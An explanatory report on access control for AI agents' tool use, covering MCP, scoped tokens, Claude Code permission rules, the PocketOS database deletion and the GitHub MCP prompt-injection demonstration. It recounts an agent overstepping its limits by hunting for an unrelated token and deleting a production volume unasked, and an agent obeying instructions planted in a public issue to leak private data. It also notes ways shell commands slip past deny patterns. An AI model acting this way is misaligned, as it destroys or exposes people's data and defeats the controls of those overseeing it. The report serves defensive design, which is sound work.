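# Access control for AI agents' tool use: tool switches, scoped tokens and client identification

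## How a tool call is authorized and what each check can see

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by reading a file, querying a database, sending an email or changing the code in a repository. It does so by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a named operation with given arguments. Access control for tool use determines which of those calls go through. The number of tools has grown quickly. Many are built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications find and call tools on separate servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools take actions.

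People who run agents have several ways to control tool calls. A *tool switch* allows a tool, blocks it, or requires the user to approve each use. An *access token* is a credential that software sends with a request to show what it may do. A *scoped token* covers only stated operations, resources or periods. *Client identification* is a server's ability to determine which piece of software sent a request, based on either a claim or proof. This becomes difficult when several clients, users or agents use a *shared credential*, which is a single key, token or account. The controls are easy to confuse because each one, when it works, results in a refused call. But they act at different points between the user and the system that the call affects, and the information available at those points differs a great deal.

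### The path of one call

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to close the duplicate bug reports in a repository of billing software. The assistant is the *host*, the application she runs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy, and keeps the full conversation in the host. So the host has nearly all the information needed to decide whether to allow a call: who the developer is, what she asked for, and which call the model has proposed.

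The host gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model picks one and fills in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them from context without the user naming any of them. When the developer wrote a sentence about duplicates, the model produced a call to `close_issue` with a repository name and a number. The same document recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the arguments before sending them, but a host may skip both.

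A *client*, the component that talks to one particular tool server, then turns the model's choice into a message. The sample call in Model Context Protocol (2026), the post that announced the July 2026 version, contains a method (`tools/call`), a tool name (`search`), one argument (`otters`), the protocol version, and the name and version of the client (`my-app`, 1.0). It has no field for the user's request or the reason for the call. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), clients report their own names and may omit them, the protocol does not verify the names, and servers should not rely on them for security decisions.

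MCP repeats the tool name in an HTTP header so a gateway (a checkpoint a company places in front of its servers) can block a tool without reading the message body. A tool's developer can also mark simple arguments to be copied into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool exposes a query's region this way, but the text of the query stays in the body. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore block queries to one region but could not tell a lookup from a deletion.

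The *tool server* receives the message, including the tool name and all the arguments, and carries it out. It may also receive an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but a server that adopts the scheme gets a token with every HTTP request and must check that it is the token's *audience*, the server for which the token was issued. MCP's architecture withholds the conversation from the tool server so that the server receives no more about the user than it needs. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it means the server cannot compare the call with what the developer asked for.

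To close the bug report, the tool server has to call the code host, the *downstream service* that stores the report. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server to pass on the token it received from the client. The tool server must use a separate token issued by the code host's own authorization server. The code host therefore sees the tool server as the caller, and it can identify the developer only if this second token represents her.

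A tool server that runs on the developer's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the host takes its credentials from its environment. The credential is usually a key in the settings the host uses to start the server. If three assistants start such a server with the same key, the code host can't use the key to tell their requests apart.

| Where the request is | Tool name and arguments | User | Client | Reason for the call |
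|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Both | Known | Known | Full conversation |
| Model | Writes both | Only as far as the context mentions her | Only as far as the context mentions it | Whatever context the host supplies |
| Gateway that reads headers | Name, and any arguments copied into headers | Through the token, if the gateway can check it | Through the token, if it identifies the client | Absent |
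| Tool server | Both | Through the token, if there is one | An unverified name, unless the token identifies the client | Absent |
| Downstream service | Its own operation and resource | Whomever the tool server's credential stands for | Normally the tool server | Absent |

The protocol's fields don't carry the reason for a call from the host to the tool server, so no later check can find it there. The arguments may hint at the reason, but the model writes them, so the hint may be wrong.

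### Who is calling and what is allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. MCP's error codes roughly follow this distinction. A server returns 401 when a token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the operation.

A server may know exactly what a token permits without having proof of who is using it. The usual token in MCP is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who holds it, so requests with a stolen token look legitimate, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The reverse problem matters just as much for agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that a server may know which agent sent a request but not know whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person.

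A tool call can be attributed to several parties. The user is the person for whom the work is done, the client is the software that sends the call, and the agent is the model together with the program that feeds it instructions and carries out its choices. People often treat these as one party. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five: the user, the operator who deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoint. Their permissions can differ. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, or an operator may expose a tool that a particular user has no right to use.

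The documentation of OpenFGA, a system for storing and checking permissions, describes a common arrangement for MCP servers. On every call, the server identifies the user, looks up whether that user may call the tool, and allows or denies the call. This check authorizes the user but does not consider the agent. The guide notes that the caller is always an agent and suggests giving agents their own entries wherever their permissions should differ from the user's, so that an administrator can revoke an agent's access without changing the user's.

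*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, "thus the unit of accountability". It also defines a *protection group*, a principal that several individuals may use. A shared API key is in effect an undeclared protection group. Permissions apply to the whole group, and so does accountability, because a log that records only the key doesn't show which user made a call.

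### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, reproduced in Levchenko's computer security course material (*Principles*, 2017). The best known is *least privilege*, the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. A program can still misuse the privileges it needs.

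A payroll program has much the same job every month, so an administrator can work out its privileges once. This is harder for an agent, whose job changes with each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an organization that lets an agent both read and export records because some of its workflows need both. A user then asks for a summary of recent records, but the model proposes a bulk export, perhaps because of an instruction in a document it read. A token check will allow the call, since the token legitimately permits exports even though this request doesn't need one.

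Zhu and Wang conclude that fixed permissions should serve as an upper bound, with a narrower permission set for each request. That seems right but incomplete, because something has to derive the narrower permission from the user's plain-language request. They list errors in this step among the threats to their design, because a misreading may block work the user wanted or leave the agent with more authority than the user intended.

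*Complete mediation*, another of the eight principles, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, a requirement that bears directly on shared credentials. MCP is well suited to checking every request because each one stands alone, and a server may not infer a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection. Whether the server can identify the source depends on what the token can prove.

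The principle also requires that if a program stores the result of a check to save time, someone updates it when permissions change. In MCP, for example, a server may list only the tools that the token permits, and clients may keep a copy of that list (for five minutes in the specification's sample response). The shorter list is useful because the model will seldom propose a tool it has not been shown. But leaving a tool off the list doesn't block calls to it, and the client's copy may be out of date, so the refusal has to come from a check on the call itself. OpenFGA's guide recommends both filtering the list and checking each call.

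A third principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. For tool switches, this favors allowing tools by name over blocking them by name. The two settings can give the same access at first, but if the server later adds a tool, it will be on if the administrator has blocked tools by name and off if she has allowed them by name.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but a program with only the authority it needs can still use that authority on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

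Users at Tymshare could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write files anywhere in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the license covered it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

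Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reason to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written but became wrong when someone later added the license. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen boolean operators.

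Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy's own remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for her output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler, even if he knew the file's name.

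A tool server can easily end up in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds a credential for many repositories, and each call specifies the repository as text in its arguments. If the server checks only that its own credential works, anyone who can influence that text can direct how the server uses its authority. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on identifiers, such as the number of a shopping basket that a tool has created, draws Hardy's distinction in almost the same words. Where callers authenticate, the guidance treats the identifier as "a name, not a capability" and recommends that the server check the caller's authorization for that identifier on every call.

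Unlike the compiler, a language model can be redirected by instructions in the text it reads. In *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in an email or a web page, the agent reads it, and the model follows them. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a form of the confused deputy, in which the attacker borrows the user's authority. (MCP also has a form of its own, in servers that relay requests to other services.) Authentication does not prevent this, since the user, the client and the token are all genuine. Limiting the token to a single repository helps, because the misled model cannot use it on any other. In that respect, such a token comes close to Hardy's capability.

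### Counting permissions

Modeling a permission as a triple of client, operation and resource makes it possible to compare the controls. Each triple means that the client may perform the operation on the resource. If every client has the same operations on the same resources, the number of permissions is the number of clients times the number of operations times the number of resources.

If the clients of three coding assistants share a token for 12 tools on 20 repositories, the token permits 3 × 12 × 20 = 720 triples of client, tool and repository. A developer who wants to close duplicate bug reports needs one client to use two tools (one to list reports and one to close them) on one repository. That is 2 triples, so the shared token permits 360 times as many as the task needs.

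| Control | Calculation | Triples left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 12 × 20 | 720 |
| Two tools left on, in one host only | (1 × 2 × 20) + (2 × 12 × 20) | 520 |
| Two tools left on, at the server | 3 × 2 × 20 | 120 |
| Token for one repository | 3 × 12 × 1 | 36 |
| Server switches and token for one repository | 3 × 2 × 1 | 6 |
| Server switches and token for one repository, bound to one client | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |

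The token reduces the count more than the switches here because it divides it by 20 (from 20 repositories to one), while the switches divide it by six (from 12 tools to two). With 40 tools and three repositories, the order would reverse. In other cases too, each control reduces a different factor and leaves the others unchanged. The switches still permit two tools on all 20 repositories, and the narrower token still permits all 12 tools on the intended repository. Neither control excludes the other two clients. To exclude them, the server has to tell the clients apart, and the name a client reports for itself is not enough.

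A developer who turns off ten tools in her assistant cuts its permissions from 240 triples to 40, but the setting applies only to that host. The other two clients keep 240 triples each because the shared token hasn't changed, which brings the total to 520. This is the figure most likely to surprise her, since the job looks finished on her screen. If she also narrows the token to one repository, 26 triples remain, 2 for her assistant and 12 for each of the other clients.

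The figure of 120 for server switches also depends on the assumption that the tool server is the only way to reach the code host. A client that holds the code host's own key can call the code host directly and bypass the tool server's switches. A restriction in the key itself, however, applies wherever anyone uses the key.

The count measures how much is permitted, not how much harm it could cause. One triple that allows deleting a repository can matter more than hundreds that allow reading bug reports. The model also treats each tool as one operation, which is often wrong. The database tool in MCP's specification accepts any SQL query as an argument, so one tool name covers both reading a table and destroying it, and a switch can only permit both or neither. A read-only database credential behind the tool would allow the reading and block the destruction.

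The triples also do not record how long a permission lasts or why someone is using it. In the last row of the table, the agent has exactly the two permissions its task needs, but it can still close a bug report that is not a duplicate.

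## Tool switches in coding assistants and the PocketOS database deletion

A coding assistant usually runs on a developer's own machine, where it can edit files, run commands and read any credentials stored there. Tool switches are the most direct way for the developer to limit it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has an elaborate set of them. Anthropic has also published a good deal about how people use these switches, and they often don't use them well.

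### How Claude Code decides whether a call runs

Anthropic documents three kinds of permission rule. An *allow* rule lets Claude Code use a tool without asking, an *ask* rule makes it prompt the user, and a *deny* rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a developer denies every command that begins with `aws` (the command-line program for Amazon's cloud) but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code blocks the listing too. A developer therefore can't make exceptions to a broad ban, but a denial also stays in force if someone later adds an allow rule.

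If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the *permission mode*. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. In `dontAsk` mode, it refuses anything the user has not approved in advance, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it skips the prompts. Anthropic advises using this mode only in an isolated environment where the agent can do no damage.

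A rule may name a whole tool or add a pattern in parentheses. Denying a tool by name removes it from the list the model receives, while denying a pattern blocks only the calls that match. Claude Code enforces both kinds of rule, whatever the model proposes. By contrast, an instruction in the project's files, such as "never push code", influences what the model tries to do but doesn't block anything.

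Take the developer who wants to close duplicate bug reports, and suppose that she has registered the code host's tool server under the name `codehost`. She might write these rules, in which `Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__codehost__list_issues"],
    "ask":   ["mcp__codehost__close_issue"],
    "deny":  ["mcp__codehost__delete_*", "Bash(git push *)"]
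  }
}
```

| Call | Result in Manual mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | Runs | An allow rule names it |
| `close_issue` | Prompt | An ask rule names it |
| `delete_repository` | The model never sees the tool | A deny rule covers its name |
| `create_issue` | Prompt | No rule matches |
| `git push origin main` | Refused | The text matches a denied pattern |
| `git -C . push origin main` | Prompt | The same push, but the text doesn't match |

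These rules suit the task fairly well, but they apply to every repository that the tool server's credential can reach, not just the billing repository. She can't fix this in the settings file, because Claude Code skips any rule there that combines an MCP tool with a pattern in parentheses. She can pass a deny rule for a particular argument when she starts the program, but allow rules can't match arguments this way because, according to Anthropic, one acceptable argument doesn't make the whole call safe. With 20 repositories, she would need 19 deny rules to exclude the others (fewer if a wildcard covers several), and might need another whenever someone created a new repository.

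Her remaining options are to read the repository name in each prompt or to write a *hook*, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call. A hook can check any argument, but she has to write the access control herself.

An organization can impose rules through *managed settings*, which its staff can't override, except for a few keys. One option makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other source, and another disables `bypassPermissions`. On a personal machine with no managed settings, if the user has not signed in with a Team or Enterprise account, a *mod* (a user-installed add-on) can approve a call that the user's own deny rule blocks.

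Tool switches are useful because they hide unneeded tools from the model and block destructive ones. They also require nothing from the service. If a code host issues only keys with full access, a company can't narrow the key, but it can turn off the deletion tool for all its Claude Code users the same day. Switches can also control actions that involve no credential, such as editing a local file.

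### What a switch doesn't reach

A shell can replace many other tools. If the developer turns off `delete_repository`, a model that can find a credential can still use the shell to send the same request to the code host with `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests.

She can restrict the shell with patterns, but a pattern matches the text of a command, and there are many ways to write the same command. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to confine `curl` to GitHub's addresses. The pattern fails to match if the command puts an option before the address, uses `https` instead of `http`, or stores the address in a variable. A permitted address may also redirect to one she didn't mean to allow. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

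Anthropic has closed many such gaps. Claude Code splits a chain of commands and checks each part, and looks past prefixes such as `timeout 30`. These exceptions have accumulated much as the file-opening rules did in Hardy's compiler story. Anthropic now states that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a firm boundary, it recommends a *sandbox*, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a shell command can reach, however the model writes the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a sandbox takes upkeep, because each new capability needs configuration and tasks that need the network can break the isolation.

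Many users have instead opened up the shell. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. The wording doesn't make clear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with an effectively unrestricted shell is either about 48% or about 24%. In either case, many lists of denied commands that look careful provide very little protection.

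The other limit is that a host's rules apply only to that host. Anthropic's terminal program, editor extensions and desktop app read the same settings files, but a session in Anthropic's cloud reads only some of them. A company can use managed settings to apply a rule to its copies of Claude Code, but the rule does not cover another vendor's assistant or a deployment script that holds the same key.

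### How often people approve prompts

An ask rule depends on someone reading the prompt. In its March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic doesn't state the sample or period for either figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

Most permission prompts concern harmless commands that users should approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges this but still finds the rate suspicious, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can reject a plan merely for being a poor way to do the job.

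A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then ran the same commands through an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

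Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that each additional prompt makes the next one less useful, which is a drawback of adding more ask rules.

The experiment has limits. Testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, and they might have read more closely on a system they were responsible for. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. But the gap is very large, and users would have to be much more careful in real work to close it.

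Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work.

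Anthropic responded with *auto mode*, in which the classifier replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier, and removes tool results so that instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. Deny rules still apply, but auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

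Because the classifier runs inside the host, it can compare a proposed deletion with what the user asked for, which a fixed rule can't do.

In Anthropic's March tests, however, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions (about nine misses, too few for a precise rate). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

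Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although in its own experiment even testers early in a session missed about five in six dangerous commands. The advice makes sense for deliberate review of a planned change, but much less for responding to yet another prompt in a long session.

Anthropic lists an example from its internal incident log among the behaviors that auto mode should block. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens. In April 2026, an agent at a small software company did something very similar and found a token.

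### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave the main account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

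According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, the company's test environment. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used `curl` to send Railway a `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the *production* database, which customers depended on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

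Railway doesn't dispute the main facts. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the customer's machine and that Railway's system treated the request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* carried a statement in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the AI as having been "granted" a fully permissioned token. That wording suggests that somebody gave the agent the token, but neither Crane's account nor Abdelwahab's supports this.

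Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He writes that Railway's token-creation process did not warn him that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab identifies the token as account-scoped, which means it gives access to everything in an account across all its workspaces.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have made a narrower token. Crane claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root", with unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could be limited to one environment. He concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

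Judging by Abdelwahab's list, Crane was wrong about environments and projects but had a point about operations. The narrower tokens that Railway describes limit *where* the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for the scheme that lets outside applications act on a user's behalf. If the custom domains belonged to production, a project token for managing them would have needed access to production, and he doesn't describe any way to let such a token change a domain but not delete a volume.

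Crane lists several safeguards he thought he had, including explicit safety rules for the agent in his project and Cursor guardrails that the company claims can stop destructive commands. The rules were written instructions to the model, and the one he quotes concerned destructive `git` commands, not databases. He doesn't specify which of Cursor's approval settings was active or whether anyone approved the `curl` command. This is the largest gap in the public record, because without those details we can't tell whether an approval prompt failed or never appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted at the time that Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement comparable to Railway's.

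When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. He presents this as a confession, but it's poor evidence of the cause because a model generates such text from the conversation, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out. The list does show that the model could state the rules when prompted, which is some reason not to rely on telling a model the rules.

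Railway had its own safeguard, a 48-hour delay before removing data, but it applied only when a customer deleted a volume in the web dashboard. A deletion through Railway's *API*, the interface for other software, took effect at once. By Crane's account, Cooper's first reaction was that this shouldn't have been possible, but it was described in Railway's documentation. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, the Railway employee sam-a explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation's warning.

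Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept volume backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that his newest recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway separately keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane first restored the old copy and started rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Two days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and he credited Cooper with doing it within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. The data loss was temporary, but it disrupted the rental companies.

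Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay was in effect when a customer complained in meirelon's forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that API deletions weren't working. Railway explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that the company had emailed a link to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab also promised to make clearer what each token can access.

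### Which control would have stopped the call

| Control | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Turning off a tool for deleting volumes | None, because the agent used the shell |
| Deny rule for `curl` | Blocks the command as the agent wrote it, but not the same request from a script |
| Approval prompt | Stops the call if the developer reads it and refuses |
| Classifier such as auto mode's | Would probably block the search for a token or the deletion, with some chance of missing both |
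| Sandbox with a list of permitted network addresses | Stops the call if Railway's API is not on the list |
| Token for the staging environment only | Railway refuses, provided that the volume belongs only to production |
| Token for domain operations only | Railway refuses, whichever client or command sends the request |
| Delayed deletion | Lets the call through but makes it reversible |

Turning off a deletion tool would have helped least. Railway runs an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and Abdelwahab claims that these make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. They may well limit what an agent can do through that server. But an agent that also has a shell and can read an account-wide token on the same disk doesn't need the server to delete data.

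A rule against `curl` would have worked better. Anthropic's sample settings file includes one, along with rules against reading `.env` files, where developers often keep credentials. Either might have interrupted this sequence if Cursor had enforced an equivalent. But Crane's token was in an unrelated file that he had little reason to think dangerous or protect with a rule.

Even an attentive person might have approved the deletion. The request contained the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, neither of which showed that the volume held production data. A developer who knew the agent was working in staging could reasonably have assumed this was a staging volume. A useful prompt would have to show the volume's name and environment, which Railway was better placed than Cursor to supply. Crane proposes that services require a confirmation that an agent can't complete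 alone, such as a message to the owner's phone.

Identifying the client that sent the request would have helped only if Railway had a different policy for agents. Railway had no such policy for this request, and it could not have told from the bearer token that an agent was using it. Accepting the token only from Railway's own command-line program would not have been enough either, because an agent with a shell can run that program too.

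Of the controls in the table, only a token limited to domain operations would have blocked the deletion without anyone predicting the agent's route or paying attention at the right moment. But Crane could not have created one with any switch on his own machine, because the service has to offer it. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, which began after the incident, Railway's customers welcomed the grace period but still asked for scoped keys.

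## GitHub's tool server: switches and token permissions compared

GitHub already issues the kind of narrowly scoped token that Railway's customers asked for. It also publishes an MCP server with tool switches. A developer who connects an agent to GitHub can limit the tools, the token or both, and compare the results on the same task.

### The server's switches

GitHub hosts a remote version of the server, and developers can run a local version. Both versions group their tools into *toolsets*. The README for version 1.4.0 (GitHub, 2026) lists twenty toolsets, five of which are on by default: `context`, `repos`, `issues`, `pull_requests` and `users`. These five include tools that push and delete files and merge *pull requests* (proposed changes to a repository's code).

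A developer can instead choose her own toolsets, list individual tools, or combine the two. She can also exclude tools, and according to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, an exclusion overrides any setting that would turn the tool on. *Read-only mode* removes every tool that can change something, even one she has listed by name. It's the easiest switch to set correctly, because she doesn't have to work out which tools those are.

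Switches for individual tools have become coarser. GitHub (2025) merged `create_issue` and `update_issue` into one tool, `issue_write`, which takes the operation as an argument. (GitHub calls bug reports and similar entries *issues*.) In the current server, a developer who wants an agent to close duplicates can't turn on closing alone, because closing is one kind of update and `issue_write` can also open new issues and rewrite existing ones. Similarly, `label_write` creates, changes and deletes labels.

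Merging tools reduces the text a model has to process, because that text includes tool descriptions. GitHub (2026) reports that merging the project-board tools cut the space their descriptions take up by about 23,000 tokens, or 50% (these tokens are units of text, not credentials). The merged issue tools still separate reading (`issue_read`) from writing (`issue_write`), so read-only mode can allow the first without the second.

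The server applies these switches, but each host's configuration sets them. The remote version reads them from the URL or from HTTP headers such as `X-MCP-Readonly`, and the local version reads them from its start command or environment. A second assistant that uses the same token but doesn't send the header gets the default tools, including those that can write.

### What each kind of token permits

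A *personal access token* replaces the user's password when software calls GitHub, and never gives more access than the user has. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes the two kinds.

A *classic* token gives access, subject to its scopes, to all the user's own repositories and all those she can access in her organizations. The important scope is `repo`, which "grants full control of private repositories", according to a comment in GitHub's code. The README lists it as the required scope for both `get_file_contents`, which reads files, and `push_files`, which writes them. A classic token therefore can't allow reading private code while forbidding changes to it, but read-only mode can, at least for calls that go through the server.

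A *fine-grained* token covers the resources of one user or organization. Its creator can restrict it to selected repositories and sets separate permissions, such as reading code or writing pull requests. The only access its creator can't remove is read access to every public repository on GitHub. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they work.

The remote server also accepts OAuth tokens, which a host obtains by sending the user to GitHub to log in and approve access. The local server now has its own login, according to GitHub (2026). The kind of access the user grants depends on whether the host's developer registered the application as an *OAuth App*, which uses scopes, or a *GitHub App*, which uses fine-grained permissions. When a tool needs a scope that the user hasn't granted, the remote server has the client ask her for it, so the client doesn't have to request every scope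 at the start. However, she can't limit the scope to one repository. If she approves `repo` so that an agent can file one issue in a public repository, she also approves access to her private ones.

| Token | Repositories | Can it allow reading but not writing? | Tools shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | All the user can reach, within its scopes | Not for private code | Those its scopes allow, plus tools for reading public repositories |
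| Fine-grained | Selected ones from one owner, plus reading all public ones | Yes | All that the switches leave on |
| OAuth App | All the user can reach, within its scopes | Not for private code | All that the switches leave on, with a request for any missing scope |
| GitHub App installation | Those the installation covers | Yes | All that the switches leave on |

The last column reflects *scope filtering*. When the server starts with a classic token, it looks up the token's scopes and hides the tools they don't cover. It can't do this for a fine-grained token, so it shows all the tools and GitHub refuses any calls the token doesn't permit. A developer therefore can't judge her exposure by the length of the tool list, because a token with narrower permissions may come with a longer list.

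According to GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering*, if the server can't look up a classic token's scopes, it logs a warning and shows every tool. This is reasonable because GitHub still checks the token when a call arrives.

In January 2026, GitHub also announced a mode in which a company runs one server for many users, each sending their own token. If a request arrives without a token, the server uses the personal access token in its own configuration, so the request gets whatever access that token allows, regardless of who sent it.

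### The Invariant Labs demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how an agent with legitimate access could disclose private data. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a GitHub account through the MCP server. The account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories with personal information.

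Anyone on GitHub can file an issue in a public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions for the agent. Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

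The attack is another example of the confused deputy problem. The agent needed to read public issues, read private files and write to the public repository. The owner was allowed to do all three, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could do them too because the server used the owner's account. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code.

Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, described the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The case is a useful test for access controls because removing any one of the three should stop an attack of this kind.

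The evidence is a single worked example from Invariant Labs, a company that sells a defense against such attacks. The company published the agent's full trace but no success rate over repeated attempts, so the example shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. A newer model might ignore the same text, but it would still have the same permissions.

Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking would avoid the leak. Invariant Labs had already pointed out that many users choose "Always Allow". Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that even users who keep the approval prompts would miss many bad calls.

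Invariant Labs also argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem through server changes. GitHub has since added two server-side defenses that partly address it. In public repositories, *lockdown mode* makes the server return only content written by people who can push code there. If anyone else wrote an issue, `issue_read` returns an error. This removes one source of malicious instructions, but it also hides genuine bug reports from outsiders, which are often why a project has a public issue tracker. The README's list of affected operations doesn't include `list_issues`, so it's worth testing whether that tool still returns outsiders' text before relying on lockdown mode.

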